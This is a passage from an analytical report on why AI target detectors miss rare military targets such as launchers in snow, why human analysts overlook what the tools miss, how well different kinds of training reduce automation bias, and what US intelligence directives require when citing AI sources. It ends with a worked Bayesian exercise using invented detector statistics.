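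### Who decides which subgroups matter?

Each of these successes depended on someone knowing that birds might appear on the wrong background. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, even methods that train without subgroup labels lost 13 to 24 points when the check set also lacked them.

Software can look for unknown subgroups. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, treats the examples that model gets wrong as the unusual ones, and trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method averaged 74.1% accuracy in the worst subgroup, barely above plain training. It would also repeat any image with a wrong label, a serious drawback if many of the "launchers" are mislabelled trucks.

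Other software groups a model's errors by visual similarity and shows the groups to a person. In 2022 Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues built 1,235 test problems, each with a hidden subgroup on which a model did badly. Their program, Domino, found the subgroup in 36% of them, which was better than earlier programs, and it took much less work than inspecting every image. But these programs search only the labelled images that a developer has, so they can't reveal that a model has a problem with snow if none of those images shows snow.

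### Choosing what to label next

A force usually has far more images than its annotators can label. Active learning uses the model to choose among them:

1. Train a first model on a small labelled set.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and pick those about which it is least certain, or which differ most from the labelled ones.
3. Have people label them, retrain, and repeat.

This approach can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In 2019, Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh, Dan Morris and colleagues used it on 3.2 million camera-trap photographs and matched the accuracy of earlier models with about 14,100 labels, a reduction of more than 99%. It should also help find rare objects. If one image in 500 shows a launcher, annotators have to look through 50,000 random images to find 100. If one in ten of the images the model selects shows a launcher, they only have to look through 1,000.

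The launchers they find this way will tend to resemble those the model already detects. An image that the model labels "truck" with high confidence won't be near the top of the list, even if it shows a new type of launcher. This method would have missed many of the errors made by the Air Force's "confidently wrong" program. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a random sample to every batch, but they will have more images to label.

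Active learning is also a good way to collect hard negatives, the look-alikes that the Israeli military reportedly failed to keep. In 2020, Stephen Mussmann, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested this on the task of deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Almost all possible pairs don't, but the standard training set had roughly equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, with few examples of the many ways two questions can differ. On a test with realistic proportions, a leading model had an average precision of 2.4%. After the researchers used active learning to select pairs that were difficult for the model, average precision rose to 32.5%.

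Hard negatives have also helped large image models. For SAM 3, a 2025 model that outlines whatever object the user names, Meta's researchers added names of similar objects that were not in the picture, up to 30 for each image. The model's score for judging whether the named object was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A military developer could do much the same with the false alarms that analysts reject every day, if the software saves the images with the correct label.

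### Synthetic images

If nobody has photographed a launcher from above, a developer can build a 3D model and render it from any angle, in any weather. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* describes a US Air Force contract under which Kitware would model objects that no satellite or drone had captured and use the models to train a detector. The article gives no measurements of whether this improved detection, and it raises the concern that a military might train a detector to find what the military fears. If an analyst guesses that a chemical weapons plant has a certain arrangement of outdoor tanks, the detector may flag a harmless factory with the same arrangement.

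There is fairly good evidence that simulated images help with ordinary photographs taken from above. RarePlanes, a collection that Jacob Shermeyer, Thomas Hossler and colleagues released in 2020, contains 14,700 labelled aircraft in real satellite images and about 630,000 in simulated ones. Models trained on the simulated images and then on roughly a tenth of the real ones performed nearly as well as models trained on all the real ones. In the same year, Sara Beery and colleagues added computer-generated deer to a camera-trap collection in which deer were rare. This considerably reduced errors on real deer, and varying the poses and lighting helped most.

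Radar is harder to simulate because the image depends on how waves bounce off every surface. Booz Allen's *Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data* describes a 2021 project for the Air Force, which had few or no radar images of some newer enemy weapons. The company simulated 120 images of each vehicle, one every three degrees around it, and added real images from the MSTAR collection. It identified five types of vehicle with over 90% accuracy. This is the vendor's account of its own work, and it doesn't give the accuracy without the simulated images. Networks trained only on real MSTAR images can reach 99% on the usual test, so the 90% result may be little evidence of what the simulation added.

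Nathan Inkawhich, Matthew Inkawhich and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2021. They trained only on simulated radar images, tested only on real ones, and got over 95% right after much work on the training method. However, whoever made the simulated images had access to the real vehicles and matched the 3D models to them in detail. A developer who has only two blurred photographs of a parade can't do that. In the later Navy and Air Force experiment, networks trained on simulated images also did clearly worse on real ones.

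A simulation also contains only the variation its designers thought to include. If they leave out mud, nets and battle damage, a million rendered launchers will all be clean, uncovered and intact. Developers should keep every real image they can for testing, because a high score on simulated images may show only that the model has learned to recognize simulated launchers.

### Have large general models solved the problem?

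Today's general image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures before a developer adapts them to a particular task, so the developer may need only a handful of pictures of launchers instead of thousands. The method of adaptation still matters. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* found that retraining all of a general model's parameters on unbalanced data made it worse on rare classes, and that adjusting only a small number of parameters worked better.

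Training on unlabelled images has produced some encouraging results. In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, including a version trained on 493 million unlabelled satellite images. When this version was used to estimate tree height in part of Kenya, its average error was 1.2 metres, compared with 4.1 metres for its predecessor. Armed forces could use their own huge archives of unlabelled imagery in the same way, but finding a rare vehicle is a very different task from measuring trees.

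Other tests from 2025 went badly for the models of the time:

- Roboflow100-VL, a set of 100 detection tasks chosen because web images seldom cover them, includes aerial pictures and X-rays. Given only the names of the objects, leading models scored below 2% on some of the medical tasks.
- On GEOBench-VLM, which asks multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images, the best model answered 41.7% correctly, about twice the rate for guessing.
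- *Vision Language Models are Biased* showed models familiar things with one change, such as an animal with an extra leg, and asked them to count. They were right about 17% of the time, and usually gave the number for the normal version.

These results may mean that scale has moved the gap without closing it. General models do well on what appears often on the web, but they still fail on rare objects and odd variants of common ones. The third test fits this interpretation particularly well, because an extra leg is the kind of decisive detail that distinguishes a modified launcher from an ordinary truck.

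On the other reading, the models can already detect most of what they need and lack only a name or a few examples. In a competition based on the Roboflow tasks, entrants received a few labelled images of each object, and the winners beat the organisers' starting model by 17 points. The earlier tests on look-alike objects and rare Wikipedia facts also fit this reading, since the necessary information was often already in the models but they didn't use it without help.

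The second reading seems right for objects that appear somewhere in public, such as an older Russian tank in snow. Models have also improved a lot since 2025, so these scores probably understate what the newest ones can do. The first reading is safer for a launcher that only one army has seen, or a district whose buildings hardly appear online. A strong model might still find such a launcher from a good written description, but an analyst would have to know enough to write it.

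### Documenting what the data contains

Developers can at least record the gaps that nobody can fill. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a datasheet, like those that accompany electronic components. In it, the data set's creators answer set questions about why and how they collected the data, who labelled it, what is missing, and which uses to avoid.

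For a detector, the most useful part would be a table that counts combinations of features instead of each feature separately. Suppose the training data includes 1,000 launchers.

| | Without a net | Under a net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 700 | 240 | 940 |
| Snow | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

A developer who reported only the totals could truthfully say that the training data included both snow and nets, even though the full table shows no examples of a launcher under a net in snow.

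Some evidence suggests that datasheets change what people notice. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a data set with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. The 11 who had a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned the problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and its participants were engineers who had the data in front of them, whereas a targeting analyst normally sees only the finished tool.

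Developers often write little about the limitations and biases of their data. In 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. The section on considerations for using the data, where limitations and biases belong, had the smallest share of the text, about 2%.

Military documentation has further difficulties. A list of blind spots would show an enemy how to hide, so a force may restrict it to people with a clearance that the analyst using the tool may not have. A vendor that builds on a general model may not know what data that model was trained on. The developer can also count only what annotators recorded, so if they didn't note whether each launcher had a net, the developer can't produce a table showing that none did.

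## Why do analysts miss what the tool misses, and does training help?

When the documentation doesn't mention a blind spot, the analyst may be the only person left who could notice it, by finding something in what the tool left unmarked. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people do this poorly. They check less when a tool is also checking, and they overlook rare things even when they do check. In the laboratory, practice with real tool failures has reduced missed events, but a warning about such failures has not.

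### When the tool raises no alert

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a program that announced when to press. The researchers warned this half that the program could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. In just over an hour, 100 events called for a response, and the program failed to announce six of them. Students with the program missed 41% of those six events, compared with 3% for students without it.

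The students underestimated the program, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, yet they still failed to watch the gauges closely enough. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour among pilots in a flight simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire. Asking analysts how far they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it.

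Students who had Skitka's program responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. All of that gain came from the 94 events the program handled correctly, and it outweighed the extra misses on the other six. A manager looking only at the totals would see the improvement but not the extra misses.

The students also obeyed about 65% of the false instructions, a higher share than that of the unannounced events they missed, so a missing alert isn't necessarily more persuasive than a wrong one. But a missing alert is harder to question because nothing prompts anyone to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 satellite images, an analyst who spent a minute per image could check all 40 alerts in 40 minutes. Checking the 960 unmarked images would take 16 hours and reveal at most four launchers.

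Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that people follow a tool mainly because they don't look at other evidence, rather than because they look and dismiss it. Seventy students read about an aircraft emergency in which the computer and the gauges indicated faults in different engines. When the text stated how reliable each source was, the students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Real work seldom puts a tool's output and the other evidence side by side, and an analyst has to open an unmarked image to see any evidence that the tool missed something.

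Professionals can make the same error. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004) compared 20 readers who judged 60 breast X-ray cases with the output of detection software and 19 readers who judged the same cases without it. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly. The researchers deliberately included many such cancers, so the result doesn't show that the software does harm in ordinary screening. The two groups also came from separate studies, so some of the difference may be due to the readers rather than the software.

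### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare things even without AI. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools, such as hammers, in pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in 100 did.

People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they become more reluctant to say that a target is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for the reluctance but no reliable change in the ability to tell objects apart. When targets really are rare, this reluctance reduces total errors but increases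 misses, as does the prior that a model learns from its training data.

Expertise made no significant difference in that analysis. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers missed more targets when these were rare. But Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the average effect is probably smaller than their estimate. And *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

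People also seem to adjust to how often each type of target appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 types of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these rare items but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An analyst who sees the old type of launcher every week could therefore overlook a new type, which is also the one the tool is most likely to miss.

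### How the two effects combine

The more targets a tool finds, the rarer they are among the images it leaves unmarked. Launchers appear in 2% of the 1,000 satellite images, but once the tool has marked 16 of the 20, they appear in only about 0.4% of the remaining 960. An analyst searching those 960 images is looking for something about five times as rare as in the full set.

We can roughly estimate from the experiments what share of the four remaining launchers the analyst would find. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, people found 93% of common targets and 70% of rare ones. In Skitka's experiment, students noticed 97% of events without the program and 59% with it, a relative drop of about 39%. Applying the same drop to the 70% for rare targets gives 43%.

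| Conditions for the analyst | Share found | Launchers found, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Common targets, no reliance on a tool | 93% | 3.7 |
| Rare targets, no reliance on a tool | 70% | 2.8 |
| Rare targets, with reliance on a tool | 43% | 1.7 |

A commander who relied on the analyst to catch 93% of the tool's misses would expect about 0.3 launchers to be missed by both. On these figures, the expected number is 2.3, about eight times as many. The calculation combines results from students watching gauges and volunteers searching pictures of luggage, and it assumes that the two effects are separate, so the true number could be higher or lower. It also assumes that the analyst opens all 960 images.

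The result is worse for a new type. In the earlier example of 100,000 vehicles, the detector missed 14 launchers of the new type, or about one in every 7,000 vehicles it left unmarked. That rate is a tenth of the limit for the very rare items in the baggage game. Even if analysts found 27% of them, as the players did, they would find about four after looking at almost 99,000 vehicles.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

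By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend training in how to critically assess a tool's output. The evidence on whether general knowledge about AI helps is mixed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. After most of these judgments, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's recommendation about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little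 knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

If they are right, a short introductory course could increase reliance on a tool. But the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI, so people with a moderate background may have differed in other ways. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. And changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some recommendations were right.

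*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public, but more worried about its dangers and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

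Kahn and colleagues take this as initial evidence that military training helps. It may, but they didn't assign anyone to training, and they tested the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. Knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for each person's group, so something else about the cadets may explain their result.

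Other recent work is less encouraging. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. Those who scored higher on AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI. All received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, and the other group scored 85%. Since every physician had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm from the errors, but it clearly didn't remove it.

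### Warnings and real failures

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested training about automation bias. They used the simulated aircraft again, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some students were told only that they could check the program's instructions, and others were told that they had to. The rest learned how to avoid two errors people make with such programs: missing events the program doesn't announce and following its false instructions.

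The lesson reduced the average number of false instructions that crews obeyed from 3.8 out of six with the ordinary briefing to 2.6. It did not significantly change the number of unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding a second crew member or printing "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly reduce either kind of error. With only about 32 crews for each type of briefing, an improvement of half an event per crew could easily have gone undetected. Still, "Verify" appeared only when the program gave an instruction, so crews had no such reminder to check when the program missed an event.

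Experiencing a tool's failures during training works better than only being warned about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that detected and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the program could fail. For half of them, it missed two of ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the test that followed, the program handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures.

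The students with this practice also checked the system more often while the program reported no problem, making about 19 requests for information a minute instead of 14. But when the program later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but didn't make them more watchful when there was no alert. An instructor who wants analysts to find launchers that the tool misses therefore needs to show them examples of missed launchers, and examples of false alarms may not help.

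The value of formal practice is less certain because the groups did about equally well when the program missed another fault later in the test, with 22% and 18% missing it. The first group had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure during the work itself. In the simulation, however, a missed fault soon pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range. An analyst who misses a launcher may never find out, and so can't learn from it in the same way.

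Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found a similar benefit when the advice was wrong, in a larger group of 88 engineering students. Of those who had seen the program make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 4.5% accepted another one at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. Close checking didn't always help, since five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

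An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results for warnings fit that conclusion, but the results for practice with failures are more encouraging. Practice doesn't prevent the bias entirely, but a fall from 80% to 18% would be valuable if it also occurred with working analysts.

### Inserting practice targets

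Another approach makes rare targets seem less rare. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was a burst of pictures with frequent targets, in which people learned after each picture whether they had been right. False alarms also increased.

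In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One picture in ten contained a T. Adding 50 practice pictures to every 250 real ones improved detection without increasing false alarms, whether the practice came in one burst or was spread through the session. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

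The benefit depended on what people practised. In one version, students looked for both a T and an O, but every practice target was the same letter. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment helped explain why, as students looked earlier at shapes resembling the target they had practised most but didn't inspect more of each picture. Practice with old launchers could therefore leave analysts just as likely to miss a new type. Practice targets needn't match the real ones exactly, since Wolfe and colleagues used different guns and knives for practice and for the real search.

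Feedback alone may do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the right answer after every picture. Most of that feedback confirms that a picture had no target. Inserting extra targets makes them more frequent, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that this higher frequency, rather than the feedback, produces the benefit.

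Airports already do something similar by projecting false images of weapons into scans of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. A military version would need many practice images when real targets are very rare. A force would have to insert about 100 to make launchers appear in 10% of the 960 unmarked images, and it may not have 100 pictures of the type it fears missing. The gain over other precautions may also be small. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

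### Teaching where a particular model fails

If developers know some of a model's weak spots, they can teach users about them directly. In a 2022 experiment, Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag showed people examples of texts on which a simulated AI was reliable or unreliable, then asked them to answer questions with its help. About half of the people who received this lesson described the AI's weaknesses correctly, and that half answered 63% of the questions correctly. Those who drew the wrong lesson answered 54% correctly, and people who received no lesson answered 57% correctly. On average, the people who were taught did only slightly better than those who weren't, and people who understood the weaknesses didn't always act on that knowledge.

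Mozannar and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a task closer to image analysis. Participants decided whether blurred street photographs contained a traffic light, with help from a detector. Software first found groups of photographs on which people relied on the detector too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and participants practised with examples. Their accuracy rose by about five percentage points, but similar practice did not significantly help people answer multiple-choice questions. Advice on when to rely on the AI, given without the practice, made people slower and less accurate.

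People learn an AI's errors more easily when the errors follow a simple pattern. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an online game in which people judged whether objects from a production line were defective. The AI's errors followed a rule about features such as colour and shape. Players learned when to overrule the AI more easily if the rule was short and always held than if it involved several features or held only some of the time. So analysts may be able to learn that a tool fails in snow, but probably not that it sometimes fails on netted launchers seen from the east.

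In a related paper that year, Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the person and AI perform worse as a team, because the AI may start to make errors where the user has learned to trust it. Units that retrain a detector every few days would have to keep relearning its weaknesses. And none of these lessons can cover a blind spot that the developers haven't found.

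### Debiasing games

The longest-lasting effects come from a programme unrelated to AI, in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded computer games that teach players to recognise errors of judgement. In two experiments reported by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in 2015, people played a game or watched a video about biases that matter in intelligence analysis, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times.

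Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then tested whether the training affected decisions outside the laboratory. In 2019 they reported on 290 graduate students who worked on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Some had played the training game beforehand, but the students didn't know that the case was related to it. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

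An analyst who assumes that an unmarked image is empty may also be ignoring evidence against a belief, so the training could plausibly help. But the shuttle case gave students the relevant information, whereas a missed launcher is in an image that nobody has a reason to open. Neither experiment measured reliance on a tool.

### Does training fade or make people distrust the tool?

Critics of such training say that its effects fade, or that it leads people to reject good advice as well as bad. Most of the experiments are too short to show whether the effects last.

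| Training | What the researchers measured | Longest time to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka and colleagues) | Events missed without an alert; false instructions obeyed | Same session |
| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Faults missed without an alert; wrong diagnoses accepted | Same session |
| Early wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Wrong diagnoses accepted | About two hours |
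| Inserted targets (Becker and colleagues) | Rare targets found without a tool | Same session |
| Lessons on a model's weak spots (Mozannar and colleagues) | Accuracy with the AI's help | Same session |
| Debiasing games (Morewedge and colleagues) | General errors of judgement | Two months or more |

Only the experiments in the first two rows measured whether people noticed what a tool had missed, and only the practice with missed faults clearly helped. The two-month result shows that training in judgement can last, but a habit of checking a screen may not, because people have little reason to keep it up when the tool is accurate.

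The evidence on distrust is more reassuring. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only partly over the next hour and a half. The affected students still kept using the program, and they checked 97% of the relevant information instead of 92%, without taking significantly longer to decide. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students became more watchful only about the function that had failed.

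The West Point study reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44% of trials, almost the same as the public. This figure appears to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change, so it doesn't support the critics or show that nearly half of the cadets distrusted good advice.

No published trial appears to have trained working intelligence or imagery analysts to look for a detector's blind spots and then counted how many they found. The cadets are the closest to working analysts, but their task showed them an aircraft in every round, so they never had to notice one the AI had failed to mark.

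## What should analysts be taught to check?

Several existing courses on AI tools mostly teach people to operate the software and use it responsibly. US intelligence directives now require analysts to state more about the AI behind a judgement. The laboratory results suggest more specific training, in which analysts practise with real misses and learn where a particular model's training data is thin.

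### Courses at NGA and in the US Army

NGA's course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), began with pilot classes in April and May 2024 and has one version for developers and one for users. Anna Rubinstein, who had earlier directed testing for Maven, led the work as NGA's first chief of responsible AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*. The lessons follow a model from requirements through data to deployment. In the final exercise, which has three rounds, each with a plot twist, students join a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses, and colleagues bring them concerns about a model.

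This format lets students practice questioning a model, but only after somebody has raised a concern. An analyst looking at an empty map gets no such prompt, and the experiments on missed faults suggest that this is when people stop checking.

In June 2024, NGA required the course only for its data and digital innovation directorate. The agency planned a formal certification and said it would ask everyone who took it to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Signing a pledge doesn't show whether someone can notice a blind spot. Probasco and colleagues call the programme an early leader in qualifying operators, but NGA does not appear to have published any results from it.

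The US Army is adding the Maven Smart System to its schools. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a planned eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate it. The Army's staff college also plans to make Maven part of the core curriculum for mid-career officers, and a data academy will offer a course on building simple tools. The official in charge of the training plan said units were receiving Maven so fast that the Army had to deliver training "as quickly as possible". The announcement gives no results and mentions no lesson on where the detectors fail.

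Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Pentagon is creating a broader AI course that will be required but "very basic." The course may be useful for other reasons, but it seems unlikely to do much to help analysts notice the rare cases that AI misses, because in the survey, people with a little knowledge of the technology followed AI's advice most often.

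### What must analysts say about an AI source?

The American rules on intelligence writing grew out of earlier failures. Congress drew on the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction when it passed the law that led to a set of analytic standards (McMahon, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set these out in a directive, *ICD 203 Analytic Standards* (2015), which now requires yearly training on them. Analysts must explain how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and why they are uncertain. A companion directive, *ICD 206*, also requires their reports to cite and describe sources.

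In December 2024, ODNI used a standard called ICS 206-01 to add rules for citing AI. The standard treats an AI tool as a source. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that readers of a computer-vision result need to know what the model learned from, how accurate it is and which threshold the analyst used. It compares a model's training data to a human source's access. A model that has never processed an image of a launcher in snow is limited in a similar way to an informant who has never visited the valley he is asked about. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes a checklist that adds precision, recall and the model's version.

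A retired Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports. But it covers publicly and commercially available information, so it should apply to a detector that reads commercial satellite images and may not apply to one that reads only classified images.

A citation rule is also easier to apply when the tool finds something than when it finds nothing. An analyst who reports a launcher that the tool marked will know to cite the tool, but one who writes "no launchers in the valley" may cite only the satellite image, even though only the tool had scanned the image. Instructors should teach analysts to cite the tool in both cases.

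ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with and be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also list their models in a shared registry and test them for unexpected changes in performance.

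Some of these duties have wide exceptions. Agencies may leave out the notice to protect operations, sources or security, and may keep some models in separate registries. The directive calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, but those standards must cover only synthetic, augmented and filled-in data. An agency could meet that minimum without recording that its real images contain no snow. The directive binds intelligence agencies, but not every military headquarters that uses their tools.

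An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued in May 2026 that the directive only partly closes the gap, and that the analytic standards themselves should cover the data an AI tool used and the reasons for choosing a model. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, analysts are still experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted work. ETO, a research project that tracks AI legislation, lists a provision requiring the director of national intelligence to brief Congress on whether the directives give analysts enough guidance.

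### Six checks

Analysts don't need to know how to build a model. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that they need to judge whether a tool suits their question, whether its training data resembles the case in front of them, and what its output represents. These are questions about evidence, which analysts already know how to ask of human sources. For a detector, they can become six checks:

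1. Where, when and with which sensor did the developers gather the examples? The analyst needs counts for combinations, such as launchers in snowy forest, as well as separate totals.
2. Which types have no label? The analyst compares the detector's list of classes with the equipment that the enemy is known or suspected to have.
3. How many test cases lie behind each score? A recall of 90% may come from 400 launchers or from ten, and perhaps none of them stood in conditions like today's.
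4. What did people discard? This covers odd-looking images that developers deleted and targets that analysts rejected. The software may also be able to display weak detections below the alert threshold.
5. What has changed since? The season, the enemy's camouflage, the model's version and the threshold can all change after a test. Small Wars Journal recommends that displays show how long ago somebody last compared the training data with current conditions.
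6. What independent source could contradict the tool? A second detector trained on the same images is a poor choice. An intercepted call, a patrol or a person searching the image would be better.

The answers about training images, labels, test cases and discarded data stay the same until somebody changes the model, so a unit can look them up once and put them on a card beside the screen. Analysts need to redo only the last two checks for each judgement.

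Ellison also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. Staff in a busy headquarters often hope to see an empty map, so instructors should have analysts practise the checks on empty maps as well as on doubtful detections.

### Exercise: a snowy valley with no detections

Students receive a map of a forested valley under snow. A detector has processed yesterday's satellite image of it and marked no launchers. Before the image arrived, the staff had estimated a 40% chance that a launcher unit was in the valley, based on intercepts and reports of supply trucks. The students also get a table of the detector's training and test data. All the figures are invented.

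| Terrain | Season | Sensor | Trucks in training | Launchers in training | Launchers in test | Launchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Summer | Satellite camera | 21,000 | 2,800 | 280 | 259 |
| Desert | Winter | Satellite camera | 6,000 | 800 | 80 | 73 |
| Forest | Summer | Satellite camera | 9,000 | 350 | 35 | 27 |
| Forest | Winter, snow | Satellite camera | 2,400 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
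| Forest | Winter, snow | Drone camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Total | | | 38,400 | 3,964 | 400 | 360 |

A student who asks only whether the training data included snow will find 2,414 examples in the table and may not notice that 2,400 of them are trucks. The detector's overall recall is 90% (360 of 400), but in snowy forest it found only one launcher in five.

Students then use Bayes' rule to work out how much the lack of detections should change the 40%:

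P(unit present, given no detections) = prior × (1 − recall) / (prior × (1 − recall) + (1 − prior))

With 90% recall, this is 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 6%. With 20% recall, it is 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.32 + 0.6), or about 35%. The formula assumes that an empty valley never produces a false alarm. If one in ten empty valleys did, the 35% figure would rise to 37%.

| Recall used | Source of the figure | Chance that the unit is there |
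|---|---|---|
| 90% | All 400 launchers in the test | 6% |
| 77% | Forest in summer | 13% |
| 20% | Forest in snow | 35% |

The 20% is uncertain because it comes from five launchers. The true recall in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the chance that the unit is present is between 16% and 40%. Even the low end is well above 6%.

A unit with several launchers gives the detector several chances to find it, but the misses are probably not independent. One unit probably hides all its launchers under the same kind of net, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the rest. If a unit had six launchers and the misses were independent, the chance of missing them all at 20% recall would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%, and the probability that the unit is there would fall to 15%. Without evidence of independence, 35% is the safer figure.

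### Wording the judgement and requesting collection

On the scale of likelihood in the US analytic standards, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. A student who uses 90% recall would therefore change the staff's estimate from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". With the recall for snow, the estimate stays at "unlikely", just as it was before the image arrived. Since a commander may hear "unlikely" as "safe", the analyst should also give the number and explain it:

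> The unit is unlikely to be in the valley, but there is about a one in three chance that it is. We have low confidence in this estimate. A detector marked no launchers in yesterday's satellite image, but in tests it found only one of five launchers in snowy forest. No analyst has searched the image.

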